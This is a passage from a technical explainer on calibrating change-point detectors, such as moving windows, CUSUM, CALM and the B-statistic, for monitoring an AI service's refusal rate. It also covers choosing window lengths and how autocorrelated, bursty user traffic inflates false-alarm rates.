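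The requirement grows in proportion to the ARL. Suppose an operator replays a record of $T$ minutes through the refusal monitor and sets the threshold at the highest value that the window statistic reaches. The threshold is too low if the record happens to contain no value as high as the right threshold for an ARL of $\gamma$. If the time to a false alarm is exponential, this has probability $e^{-T/\gamma}$, so a 90% guarantee requires

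$$T \ge \gamma\ln 10 \approx 2.3\,\gamma.$$

For an ARL of one month, the operator would need about ten weeks of normal traffic. Few services stay unchanged for that long.

### A formula for the threshold

One way to avoid such a long record is to derive the ARL mathematically. Li, Xie and colleagues (2015), in *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection*, do this for a statistic based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They compare the window with several blocks of reference data, each as long as the window, and compute the MMD for each block. The *B-statistic* is the average of these values divided by its standard deviation, which they calculate from the reference data. For a high threshold $b$, their approximation is

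$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{b^2/2}}{b}\left[\frac{2L-1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L(L-1)}\;\nu\!\left(b\sqrt{\frac{2(2L-1)}{L(L-1)}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

$$\nu(u) \approx \frac{(2/u)\left(\Phi(u/2)-0.5\right)}{(u/2)\,\Phi(u/2)+\varphi(u/2)}.$$

The function $\nu$ corrects for the monitor checking the statistic only once per measurement. It is close to 1 when the statistic moves in tiny steps and falls as the steps get larger. For $L = 50$ and $b = 3$, $\nu$ is about 0.60 and the ARL is about 3,100 measurements, shorter than the 5,085 for a moving sum with the same window and threshold. MMD is built from pairs of measurements, and each new measurement replaces about $2/L$ of the pairs in the window, so the statistic changes faster than a moving sum.

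The formula treats the B-statistic as normally distributed, but its distribution stays skewed even when the window is long. It therefore reaches high values more often than the formula assumes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theory tends to set thresholds too low, especially for short windows. Their remedy is to estimate the skewness $\kappa$ (the average cube of the standardised statistic) and solve

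$$\theta + \frac{\kappa\,\theta^2}{2} = b$$

for $\theta$. They then replace the exponent $-b^2/2$ in the false-alarm rate with $\theta^2/2 + \kappa\theta^3/6 - \theta b$. If $b = 3$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, then $\theta = 2$ and the exponent rises from $-4.5$ to $-3.33$. False alarms become about three times as frequent as the uncorrected formula predicts.

The threshold from the normal formula can need a large correction on real data. Li and colleagues searched recordings of background noise for the onset of speech, with up to 50 measurements in the block under test. For a 1% chance of a false positive in one search, resampling the reference data gave a threshold of 4.85, compared with 3.23 from the normal formula and 4.61 from the corrected one. With blocks of up to 150 measurements and a 10% chance, the corrected threshold was too high, at 3.94 compared with 3.21 from resampling.

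Li and colleagues argue that modest errors in the threshold do little harm because the detection delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. But the ARL grows exponentially with the threshold, so the same errors can substantially change how often an operator sees false alarms.

### Simulating streams from the reference sample

Cobb and colleagues instead set thresholds by simulation. Their procedure, CALM, works for any statistic that compares a window with a reference sample. It uses the fact that even a modest sample can be recombined into many different windows. A day of reference minutes contains only 144 non-overlapping ten-minute windows, but there are about $10^{25}$ ways to pick ten minutes from it.

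For a target ARL of $\gamma$, the monitor should have a probability of $1/\gamma$ of raising a false alarm at each test, given that it hasn't raised one before. CALM finds the thresholds that achieve this:

1. Set aside $2L-1$ randomly chosen reference measurements and treat them, in random order, as a mock stream. The remaining $m-2L+1$ measurements serve as the reference sample for that stream.
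2. Compute the window statistic for each of the $L$ full windows in the mock stream.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, with a new random choice each time.
4. Set the first threshold so that a share $1/\gamma$ of the mock streams exceed it at the first window, and discard those streams.
5. Set the second threshold so that a share $1/\gamma$ of the *remaining* streams exceed it at the second window. Discard those, and continue in the same way through all $L$ windows.
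6. In live monitoring, use the $L$ thresholds in order, and then keep the last one permanently.

The discarding imitates live monitoring, where the second test happens only if the first raised no alarm. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the absence of an alarm in the first window makes one in the second less likely at the same threshold. The threshold therefore has to fall slightly to keep the probability of a false alarm constant. With a known baseline and a target of 7,721 minutes, the refusal monitor's first threshold would be about 3.65, and the thresholds would settle at about 3.5 over the next nine minutes. Keeping 3.65 permanently would give an ARL of about 13,300 minutes.

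#### Why the thresholds stop changing

At the first test, all the measurements in the window are new. At the second, $L-1$ of them have already been in one window that raised no alarm. By the $L$-th test, the oldest measurement has been in $L-1$ such windows, the next oldest in $L-2$, and the newest in none. At every later test, a new measurement replaces the oldest, so the pattern stays the same. Cobb and colleagues conclude that the threshold can stay fixed from the $L$-th test onward, which is why mock streams of $2L-1$ measurements are long enough.

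The argument is very nearly exact. Windows from further back share no data with the current one, but they still influence it slightly because they overlap with the windows in between. The moving-sum formula neglects the same influence when it assumes that the chance of going another window length without an alarm settles at a constant.

CALM's short streams are useful when the reference sample is small. With a window of 25, each stream needs only 49 measurements. The $1/e$ method for a known baseline requires simulated streams as long as the target ARL, so for a target of 5,000, a reference sample of 1,000 measurements can't supply even one stream without reusing measurements.

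#### Why the mock stream has to be separate

The procedure removes the mock stream's measurements from the reference sample, although leaving them in would be simpler. If they stayed, some measurements would be in both the window and the reference sample. Because a measurement is perfectly similar to itself, the two would look more alike than a real window and the reference sample do. The thresholds would then be too low, causing too many false alarms.

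Cobb and colleagues tested the effect of drawing both the mock window and its reference sample with replacement, using 1,000 reference measurements and a window of 25. The resulting distribution of the statistic was accurate for one-dimensional data, but its values became noticeably too low as they added dimensions, especially for MMD. In high dimensions most pairs of measurements are dissimilar, so the few identical pairs have more influence on the average. Keeping the two sets separate is therefore most important for high-dimensional data such as embeddings.

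Setting some reference measurements aside also allows the monitor to start immediately instead of waiting for the first window to fill. Cobb and colleagues suggest filling the window with $L$ of these measurements, and drawing again if they exceed the first threshold. The first live measurement then replaces the oldest one, and the monitor compares the new window with the second threshold.

### How accurate the thresholds are

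Cobb and colleagues compared CALM with the B-statistic's formula, including its skewness correction, on simulated data. They used 1,000 reference measurements, a window of 25, 25,000 mock streams, and target ARLs of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. They repeated the comparison for 100 reference samples, with 500 runs for each.

With CALM, the average run length (ARL) was within about 1% of the target, whether the statistic was MMD or the density difference. With the B-statistic's formula, the average error was 25% for data from a 20-dimensional normal distribution, where the actual ARL was too long. For points spread evenly over a square, the average error was 20%, but the ARL went from about 30% too long at a target of 128 to about 30% too short at 1,024, so an operator couldn't correct the error with a fixed factor. An older method for the density difference, which also sets its threshold by resampling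 but ignores the overlap between windows, had an error of about 20%. The original form of that method gave ARLs that were orders of magnitude too long.

CALM's run lengths also closely followed the intended geometric distribution, in which the chance of a false alarm is the same at every test. The B-statistic's monitor had too few short runs and too many long ones.

On the tissue scans described earlier, CALM's average run length was 4,949 scans, against a target of 5,000. Cobb and colleagues trained the network that compresses the scans on a separate set of scans, which they left out of the reference sample. An operator who compresses embeddings should do the same, because a network usually represents its training data better than new data, and the difference could look like a shift.

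The 1% errors are averages over 100 reference samples in the simulations and 150 configurations in the tissue study. They show that CALM has little systematic error, but not how close any one operator would get to the target. With 25,000 mock streams and a target of 1,024, only about 24 streams exceed each threshold, so chance variation in the simulation alone gives any one monitor's false-alarm rate a standard error of about 20%. Using more mock streams would reduce this error and take little extra compute.

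They wouldn't reduce the error from the reference sample. If the operator happened to record a day with unusually few refusals, every mock stream also has unusually few refusals, and CALM sets the threshold as if that were normal. Its thresholds therefore lack the 90% guarantee that Gandy and Kvaløy's method aims for. The formula's errors of 20% to 25% also seem less serious, because an estimate from a full day of reference minutes that is off by one standard error in the unfavorable direction shortens the refusal monitor's ARL by about as much. Ray Choudhury and Xie acknowledge this dependence on the sample by stating their limits on the ARL for a given calibration sample.

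### Calibrating to a fixed period

Some operators care less about the average interval between false alarms than about the chance of one in a given period, such as a week on call. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, set the threshold for this case from the extremes of simulated streams, as in the week-long simulations described earlier. They want the limit on this chance to hold for any period of the chosen length after monitoring begins, which requires normal behaviour to stay stable.

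They compared the calibrated threshold with simpler rules in a simulation of daily tests over 14 days, with a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%. Testing each day at the 5% level gave a false alarm in 31% of streams, while the calibrated threshold gave a false alarm in 11%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted probability by the number of tests, gave a false alarm in only 6% because it does not account for the overlap between successive tests. When the mean of a single measurement rose by one standard deviation, the calibrated monitor detected the change within the 14 days in 45% of streams, compared with 37% for Bonferroni.

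They also applied the method to smartphone location data from 40 adolescents and young adults, and it flagged 86 changes in 34 of the participants. Nobody knew when their behaviour had really changed, so the number of false alarms among the 86 is unknown.

Leong used this kind of calibration in the benchmark on safety classifiers, taking the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from each of 50 streams without a shift and setting the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. The nominal false-alarm rate was 3% for all four classifiers, but the measured rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa.

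Much of that spread could be chance, because the 97th percentile of 50 values depends on only the two or three largest. Even with 50 independent streams, the true false-alarm rate of a threshold chosen this way would average about 5%, and rates between 1% and 10% would not be unusual. Leong's streams were also far from independent. They came from one pool of 1,000 harmless prompts, with starting points 50 prompts apart, so neighbouring full-length streams shared 450 of their 500 prompts. Some streams were shorter than 500 prompts and had fewer opportunities to reach a high value, which tends to make the threshold too low.

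The false-alarm test also reused calibration prompts, since one of the calibration streams contained exactly the 500 prompts that made up every control stream. Leong notes that the measured rates are therefore not an independent estimate. An operator can avoid this by splitting the normal traffic in two before starting, then setting the threshold on one part and counting false alarms on the other.

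Leong's design does account for chance variation between reference samples. The monitor uses the first 100 or 200 scores of each stream as its reference sample, so the 50 maxima include that variation. With enough streams, this makes the false-alarm rate right on average over reference samples, but the rate may still be wrong for an operator whose first 100 scores were unusual.

### What shuffling assumes

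None of these resampling methods preserves the order in which real requests arrived. CALM draws its mock streams at random, as does Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap. Leong's streams come from a collection of separate prompts that never had an order of arrival. Shuffling is harmless if the measurements are i.i.d., because every order is then equally likely. But it removes patterns found in real traffic, such as rush hours and repeated refusals when a user rephrases a refused request.

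The published tests of CALM could not reveal this problem. The simulated data were independent by design. In the tissue study, the 15,000 runs without a change add up to about 74 million scans, so Cobb and colleagues must have drawn the same scans many times. Their 1% accuracy applies to streams built in these ways.

Assuming independence also lets CALM work with so little data. It reached an ARL of 1,024 with 1,000 reference measurements because it could rearrange them. An operator who replays the same 1,000 measurements in their original order has only one stream, which by the $2.3\,\gamma$ rule guarantees an ARL of only about 430. Does and colleagues found little research on guaranteeing a minimum ARL when the data are autocorrelated.

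## Choosing the window length

The refusal monitor has used a ten-minute window so far, but other lengths would work too. A short window fills with new data soon after a change, but its average is noisy. A long window averages out more of the noise, so it can detect smaller shifts, but it still contains mostly old measurements for some time after a change.

### Estimating the delay

Suppose the mean jumps by $A$ standard deviations of a single measurement. After $n$ new measurements, the expected value of the window statistic is $nA/\sqrt{L}$, and it keeps rising until the window is full, when it reaches $A\sqrt{L}$. Setting it equal to the threshold gives a rule of thumb for the delay:

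$$n \approx \frac{h\sqrt{L}}{A}, \qquad \text{provided } A\sqrt{L} > h.$$

The refusal rate in a single minute has a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points, so a jump from 2% to 3% means $A = 1.75$. With $L = 10$ and $h = 3.5$, the expected value crosses the threshold after 6.3 minutes, so the alarm comes at about the seventh minute. A 50-minute window needs a threshold of only about 3.14 for nearly the same ARL of 7,700 minutes, but it takes about 13 minutes to detect the same jump.

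The 50-minute window is instead faster for a jump to 2.2%, where $A = 0.35$. With the ten-minute window, the statistic averages only 1.1 once the window is full, which is 2.4 below its threshold. An alarm then requires a high value by chance, as a false alarm does. The monitor behaves like one on unchanged traffic with a threshold of 2.4, and the average delay is about 300 minutes. With the 50-minute window, the statistic averages 2.5 once the window is full, only 0.7 below its threshold, so ordinary variation soon raises it enough to trigger an alarm. About a third of alarms come before the window has filled, and the average delay is about 90 minutes.

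*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect in simulated streams. A window of 50 observations quickly detected a jump of one standard deviation but missed a jump of 0.2 standard deviations. This follows from the rule, because the larger jump raises the statistic for a full window by 7.1 and the smaller one raises it by 1.4.

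The rule also shows how much a longer ARL delays detection. Raising the ten-minute monitor's threshold from 3.5 to 3.96 reduces false alarms from one every 5.4 days to one a month and delays detection of a jump to 3% by less than a minute. The added delay is much longer for shifts too small to satisfy $A\sqrt{L} > h$, because their detection delay grows almost as steeply with the threshold as the ARL does.

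### Faults that affect only some requests

The condition $A\sqrt{L} > h$ is equivalent to

$$L > \left(\frac{h}{A}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a shift half as large therefore requires a window four times as long. This matters most for faults that affect only some of the traffic. If a fault affects a share $p$ of requests at random, the mean shifts by $pA$, and the window has to be $1/p^2$ times as long as for a fault that affects every request.

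Suppose a fault raises the refusal rate from 2% to 5% on the requests it affects. If it affects every request, a window of about 270 requests is enough for the expected value of the statistic to reach a threshold of 3.5. If it affects 16% of requests, as the worst of the Claude server bugs did, the overall rate rises only to 2.48%, and the window has to contain about 39 times as many requests, or roughly 10,400, which is 17 minutes of traffic.

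An operator who can separate the affected traffic, for example by server or product feature, avoids most of this penalty. A monitor on the affected 16% again needs about 270 requests, which arrive in just under three minutes. But the operator then has to run a monitor for every server or feature, and each monitor needs a higher threshold to keep the joint ARL the same.

A better statistic cannot remove the inverse-square relation between the size of a shift and the delay in detecting it. Moen (2025), in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, proves that one detector finds a jump of size $\phi$ in the mean within a delay proportional to $\sigma^2/\phi^2$ times a logarithmic factor. This matches a known lower limit on the delay of any detector that keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level. CUSUM, which is usually designed for a given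 ARL, follows the same inverse-square relation.

### CUSUM

CUSUM has no window length. If the measurements have density $f_0$ before the change and $f_1$ afterwards, its statistic is

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\ C_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)}\right), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

The logarithm is positive when the new measurement is more probable under $f_1$ than under $f_0$. The sum therefore tends to fall before the change and rise after it. It restarts from zero whenever it would become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ passes a threshold $b$.

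For a normal distribution whose mean rises by $A$ standard deviations, the logarithm is $A(z - A/2)$, where $z$ is the standardised measurement. An operator might design the refusal monitor to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, which increases the expected count from 12 refusals a minute to 18. Each minute then adds about 0.51 to the sum for every refusal above the midpoint of 15, and subtracts 0.51 for every refusal below it. A threshold of about 7.4 gives an ARL of 7,700 minutes, and the monitor detects the rise after about 5.5 minutes on average.

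The restart at zero keeps old data from hiding a change. Romano and colleagues also tested a statistic that sums the whole stream without restarting. It performed poorly when they put 8,000 additional normal measurements before the jump, because it averaged the new data with all the old. The restart also helps date the change. Watson, Septier and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* that the last time the statistic was at zero gives an estimate of when the change began. In their illustration, CUSUM detected a jump of 0.1 standard deviations after 51 measurements. The log-likelihood ratios for those measurements add up to only about 0.26 on average, so luck or a low threshold must have helped.

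#### In what sense it is optimal

Among all detectors with an ARL of at least $\gamma$, CUSUM has the smallest delay by Lorden's criterion, which assumes the worst-case data before the shift. Lorden proved in 1971 that this holds asymptotically as the ARL grows, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it holds exactly for every ARL.

CUSUM is slowest to detect a change when the earlier data have left its statistic at zero. A fixed window can start at a much greater disadvantage, because unusually low counts from before the change hold its statistic down until they leave the window.

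Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, give a simple approximation for this smallest delay. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ guarantees an ARL of at least $\gamma$, and the delay is then approximately

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}, \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\!\left[\ln\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right].$$

Here $I$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average evidence that one measurement provides after the change. For a shift in a normal mean, $I = A^2/2$, which explains the inverse-square relation. For the rise to 3%, $I = 1.53$ and $\ln 7{,}700 = 8.95$, which gives about 6 minutes.

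#### When the assumed change is wrong

The optimality result requires the operator to know both distributions, though versions of CUSUM based on betting, described later, relax this requirement. The table shows the detection delays when the refusal rate rises by a different amount than the monitor was designed to detect. All the monitors have an ARL of about 7,700 minutes. The delays are approximate averages in minutes. They assume normally distributed counts with an unchanged standard deviation, and the CUSUM figures also assume that the statistic is at zero when the change occurs.

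| Monitor | Rise to 3% | Rise to 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 10, $h = 3.5$ | 7 | 300 |
| Window of 50, $h = 3.14$ | 13 | 90 |
| Window of 100, $h = 2.93$ | 17 | 84 |
| CUSUM designed for 3% | 5.5 | 500 |
| CUSUM designed for 2.2% | 11 | 85 |

A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the refusal rate to 3% is the fastest monitor for that rise but the slowest for a rise to 2.2%. At 2.2%, a typical minute has about 13 refusals, below the midpoint of 15, so the sum still tends to fall. Romano and colleagues note that, in general, a CUSUM can have almost no power to detect changes less than half the size it is designed for.

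Designing a CUSUM for a change that is too small does much less harm than designing it for one that is too large. The CUSUM designed for 2.2% detects both rises faster than the 50-minute window, and it detects the larger one in 11 minutes, compared with 17 for the 100-minute window. If the operator expects a lasting change and can name the smallest one that matters, a CUSUM designed for that change is better than a long window. The ten-minute window is still faster for the large jump.

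### Changes that end

Lorden's criterion assumes that the change is permanent, so a detector will eventually find it. But an outage in a search tool may last only ten minutes. If an operator can prevent harm only while a fault lasts, the probability of an alarm before the fault ends is the more relevant measure.

If a change lasts $\ell$ measurements, the expected value of the window statistic peaks at $A\sqrt{L}$ when the window is shorter than the change and at $A\ell/\sqrt{L}$ when it is longer. This peak is highest when $L = \ell$. For example, if the refusal rate rises to 3% for exactly ten minutes, the expected value for a ten-minute window peaks at 5.5, far above its threshold of 3.5, and the monitor almost always detects the rise. For a 50-minute window, the peak is 2.5, below its threshold of 3.14. That monitor misses the rise more than a third of the time, and many of its alarms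 come after the refusal rate has returned to normal.

Noonan compared the power of fixed windows and CUSUM in simulations of two temporary changes, with an ARL of 500. One was a shift of one standard deviation lasting 10 measurements, and the other was a shift of half a standard deviation lasting 20. The window lengths ranged from half to twice the duration of the change. In both cases, the window that matched the duration exactly was the most powerful test. It was more powerful than CUSUM even though CUSUM was given the true size of the shift, which the window doesn't need.

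However, this advantage depends on the window length being close to the shift's duration. Noonan also tested a statistic that takes the maximum over all durations between two limits, such as 5 and 20 measurements. It requires knowing the size of the shift, and it was more powerful than CUSUM in both examples. Noonan recommends it over a single window unless the operator happens to choose a length close to the true duration. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) reports a similar pattern for 20 streams monitored together. The moving average did better when its length matched the signal's duration, but it did poorly compared with other methods when the signal lasted longer.

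Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, derive a rule from what the operator knows about the duration:

- If the operator knows nothing about it, maximising the likelihood leads to ordinary CUSUM.
- If there is an upper limit, it leads to a CUSUM that considers only changes beginning within that many measurements of the present.
- If the duration is known, it leads to a fixed window of that length. When the duration varies, they recommend setting the window to the shortest one.

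The simulations used shifts of one standard deviation and thresholds that gave every detector the same probability of a false alarm within a short period. For changes lasting 5 to 10 measurements, with a false-alarm probability of 1% in any 10 measurements (an ARL of about 1,000), a window of 5 detected 41.8% of changes before they ended, compared with 39.5% for the restricted CUSUM and 36.6% for ordinary CUSUM. These figures average over the durations and assume the least favourable starting time. The window could raise alarms before it was full, using adjusted thresholds for the first few measurements. A standard window, which has to fill first, detected 38.4%.

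The detectors ranked differently at longer ARLs. For changes lasting 7 to 15 measurements and an ARL of about 150,000, the restricted CUSUM detected 16.3%, ordinary CUSUM 13.7% and the adjusted window of 7 12.6%. Stricter thresholds make the additional data in longer changes more valuable, and a window of 7 cannot use the data beyond its 7 measurements. An operator who wants very few false alarms therefore has less reason to match the window to the shortest fault. However, none of these detectors is reliable in that setting, since each misses more than 80% of the changes.

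### Estimating the new distribution from a window

Operators usually know what normal traffic looks like but not what the next fault will do to it. Xie and colleagues combine a window with CUSUM to avoid having to specify the change in advance. Their *window-limited CUSUM* uses the latest $w$ measurements to estimate the parameters $\theta$ of the new distribution, such as its mean, and inserts the estimate into the CUSUM formula:

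$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1}) + \ln\frac{f(X_t;\hat\theta_{t-1})}{f_0(X_t)}.$$

Some earlier papers use the same name for the restricted CUSUM that Sokolov and colleagues tested, which requires a known $f_1$. The refusal monitor estimates the current refusal rate, $\hat\theta_{t-1}$, from the previous $w$ minutes, then checks whether the next minute's count is more probable at that rate than at 2%.

The estimate must exclude the newest measurement. Otherwise the estimated distribution would fit that measurement too well, and the sum could rise even when the data's distribution has not changed. With the measurement excluded, $f(\cdot\,;\hat\theta_{t-1})$ is a probability density chosen before $X_t$ arrives. This is enough to prove that a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ still guarantees an ARL of at least $\gamma$ when the data are independent and $f_0$ is known.

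The window now has a different job. It needs enough data for a usable estimate, but it does not have to contain all the evidence for an alarm, because the sum continues to accumulate after measurements have left the window. With $K$ parameters and the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, estimation error reduces the average evidence per measurement from $I$ to about

$$I - \frac{K}{2w}.$$

If $w$ is too small, this is negative and the sum doesn't tend to rise even after a change. If $w$ is too large, old data take a long time to leave the estimate. Xie and colleagues find that the best length for a long ARL is approximately

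$$w \approx \frac{1}{I}\sqrt{\frac{K\ln\gamma}{2}}.$$

For the refusal rate, $K = 1$, and the formula gives a window of about 35 minutes for a rise to 2.2% and one or two minutes for a rise to 3%. The main alternative is the *window-limited generalised likelihood ratio*, which tries every starting point in the window and fits the new distribution separately for each. In theory, it needs a window at least as long as CUSUM's detection delay, which is about 146 minutes for the rise to 2.2%.

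Embeddings are harder to monitor because $K$ is large. In the earlier example with 768 independent coordinates, a shift of 0.5 in one of them gives $I = 0.125$. If the monitor estimates all 768 means, $w$ must exceed 3,072 measurements for the sum to tend to rise.

Xie and colleagues prove that the method is *first-order optimal*. If $w$ grows with the ARL $\gamma$, but more slowly than $\ln\gamma$, the ratio of the method's worst-case delay to that of a CUSUM with the correct $f_1$ approaches one. With the best window, their upper bound on the ratio's excess over one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln\gamma}$, which falls only from 0.33 to 0.24 as the ARL rises from 7,700 to 43 million. The result therefore doesn't guarantee a small excess at the ARLs that operators use.

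In simulations with one-dimensional normal data, the generalised likelihood ratio detected a shift of one standard deviation sooner than window-limited CUSUM, provided its window was long enough. It performed much worse with a window of 10 than with a window of 30. Window-limited CUSUM was faster at detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. It also takes less computation, because it fits one estimate per measurement instead of one for every possible starting point.

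### Running several windows at once

An operator who doesn't know the size or duration of the next change can monitor several window lengths in parallel and raise an alarm when any of them passes its threshold. For the refusal rate, windows of 10 and 50 minutes work well together. If their false alarms were independent, each would need an ARL of about 15,400 minutes to keep the joint ARL at 7,700, which raises the thresholds to about 3.69 and 3.37. The pair still detects a rise to 3% in about 7 minutes. It detects a rise to 2.2% in less than two hours, compared with five hours for the 10-minute window alone. The thresholds can be set a little lower in practice, because the two windows share data and some of their false alarms coincide.

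Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for window-limited CUSUM. Running every window length from 1 to $W$ with a common threshold $b$ gives

$$\text{ARL} \ge \frac{e^b}{W},$$

so a threshold of $\ln(W\gamma)$ guarantees the desired ARL. With 15 lengths and a target of 7,700 minutes, the threshold rises from 8.95 to 11.66. The additional 2.7 takes a CUSUM about two minutes to accumulate after a rise to 3%, but about 44 minutes after a rise to 2.2%. This is a cautious figure, since the proof adds up the false alarms of all the windows as if none coincided. In the simulation with a shift of one standard deviation, the parallel version with 15 windows did almost as well as the single best window.

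Romano and colleagues go further and consider every possible length. They use the known result that, for a shift in a normal mean, maximising the standardised moving sum over all window lengths is equivalent to maximising CUSUM over all sizes of change. Their algorithm, FOCuS, computes this maximum without checking every length, because most starting points can never again give the largest value. The number of starting points it keeps grows with the logarithm of the stream's length and averages fewer than 15 at the millionth measurement.

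They compared FOCuS with grids of CUSUMs and a set of 20 moving sums on lasting changes, at an ARL of one million. The moving sums had noticeably the longest detection delays, while FOCuS and 20 CUSUMs designed for different sizes of change performed similarly. Lasting changes favour detectors that accumulate evidence, because they continue to provide evidence after a fixed window has filled. The comparison therefore gives little information about short faults, for which Noonan found that a matched window has an advantage.

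Moen tests a changing set of starting points, spaced so that their number also grows only logarithmically. If the stream is at least twice as long as the time since the change, one of the tested stretches contains only data from after the change, and at least half of that data. With a known baseline, the expected value of its statistic is at least $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, of that for the best length. The same spacing works for a few fixed windows. With windows of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, any change lasting between 10 and 160 minutes fills at least one window that is more than half as long as the change.

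## How real user traffic changes the false-alarm rate

The refusal monitor's ARL of 7,721 minutes, or 5.4 days, is based on every request having a 2% chance of refusal, regardless of who sends it, when, or what came before. Real users rephrase refused requests, submit jobs in batches, sleep at night and gradually find new uses for an assistant. These habits make the window statistic vary more than calculated, or move its average away from zero. The ARL is so sensitive to the threshold that small effects of either kind can multiply the number of false alarms.

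### Refusals that come in runs

A user who rephrases a refused request often gets another refusal a minute or two later, so minutes with many refusals tend to cluster. If the correlation between refusal counts in neighbouring minutes is 0.2, a minute with 10 more refusals than normal is followed, on average, by a minute with 2 more than normal.

Averaging over a window removes less noise when neighbouring minutes err in the same direction. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between minutes $k$ apart, the variance of the window mean is

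$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{L}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

The bracketed term is 1 for independent data. If the correlations shrink geometrically (0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on), it is 1.44 for a ten-minute window, which raises the standard deviation of the ten-minute average from 0.18 to 0.22 percentage points. The alarm threshold is still a refusal rate of 2.63%, but that is now only 2.9 standard deviations above normal, so the ARL falls from 7,721 minutes to roughly 1,200 minutes (20 hours).

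This figure is approximate because it is the ARL for independent data at the lower threshold. Autocorrelation also makes neighbouring windows more alike, so the true ARL is somewhat longer. The same calculation gives about 2,900 minutes for a correlation of 0.1 and about three hours for 0.5.

Engineers have long faced this problem in factories. *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods for Autocorrelated Data* (Chin and Apley, 2008) credits Goldsmith and Whitefield with showing in 1961 how autocorrelation affects the false-alarm rate of CUSUM charts. It explains that positive autocorrelation usually increases the variance of the charted statistic, which makes limits designed for independent data too narrow. In 1988 Alwan and Roberts proposed fitting a time-series model and charting its prediction errors instead, a method that Wardell analyses in *Statistical process control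 of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*.

A shift is harder to detect in correlated data than in independent data, even after the false-alarm rate has been corrected. Chin and Apley simulated a lasting shift of size 0.5 with every chart set to an ARL of 500. One well-tuned chart took an average of 28 measurements to detect the shift when the data were independent, and 354 when neighbouring measurements had a correlation of 0.9.

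Autocorrelation doesn't shorten the ARL if the limits use the right standard deviation. In *Control charts for monitoring the mean of AR(1) data*, Wieringa (1998) studied charts that test each measurement by itself, with limits at three true standard deviations. The ARL was longer for autocorrelated data than for independent data, and Wieringa cites a proof by Schmid that this holds for normally distributed processes in general. The ARL is longer because high values come in clusters, as they do with overlapping windows.

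The false alarms come from underestimating the standard deviation. In Wieringa's model, each measurement keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the previous one's deviation from the mean and adds a random disturbance with standard deviation $\sigma$. The measurements have a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$, which is $1.25\sigma$ when $\phi = 0.6$. Limits set at $3\sigma$ are therefore only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, and 1.6% of normal measurements fall outside them instead of 0.27%. The refusal monitor similarly underestimates the spread of ten-minute averages when it calculates that spread with a formula for independent requests.

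### Conversations, retries and batches

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service in *ServeGen*. In 12 hours of traffic to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they identified 57,205 multi-turn conversations, which contained just under 10% of the requests. These conversations averaged about 3.5 turns, usually around 100 seconds apart.

If each conversation has $m$ turns and the outcomes of any two turns have correlation $r$, the variance of the number of refusals is

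$$1 + (m-1)r$$

times as large as for independent requests, provided that the whole conversation falls within the window. With 3.5 turns and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.5. If all the traffic consisted of such conversations, the refusal monitor's ARL would be about 1,000 minutes. If they made up 10% of requests and the rest were independent, it would be about 5,800. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses parts of some conversations, so the true share may be higher. They also didn't measure refusals, so the correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption.

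Automated requests come much closer together. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform. When a user sent another request to the same model, it came within 0.1 seconds about half the time and within 10 seconds about 80% of the time. Retries this fast usually fall within the same minute, which makes that minute's count more variable than the binomial formula predicts, even if consecutive minutes are uncorrelated.

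A single customer can also trigger an alarm. Ten normal minutes contain 120 refusals on average, and the threshold is 158, so a script that sends 40 extra requests, all refused, is enough, even at less than 1% of the traffic. Large customers can have even more influence. Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests to one of Alibaba's smaller models. If most requests come from a few dozen programs, 600 requests can contain much less independent information than 600 requests from different people.

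Traffic is also concentrated in time. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.48 billion requests. For the least bursty group of models, about 9.5% of an hour's requests arrived in the busiest 5% of seconds. For small models, the share sometimes reached 15% to 18%.

Bursts can change what the window contains as well as how many requests it receives. Xiang and colleagues compared real traffic with artificial traffic resampled to match its overall statistics. In the real traffic, the average request length over three seconds varied with the number of requests, probably because bursts came from a few customers with their own habits. The resampled traffic barely showed this relationship. CALM's shuffling would also remove it, which could make the threshold too low.

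### Dependence that changes over time

The strength of the dependence may vary over time. Requests to Alibaba's largest general-purpose model, for instance, came in bursts throughout one Monday and Tuesday but more steadily by Thursday and Friday.

Cai, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Distributional change point analysis*, tested what changing dependence does to detectors that assume i.i.d. data. They simulated records of 400 to 2,000 time points, with 80 to 400 coordinates at each point. Every coordinate followed

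$$Z_t = a_t Z_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a_t^2}\,\varepsilon_t,$$

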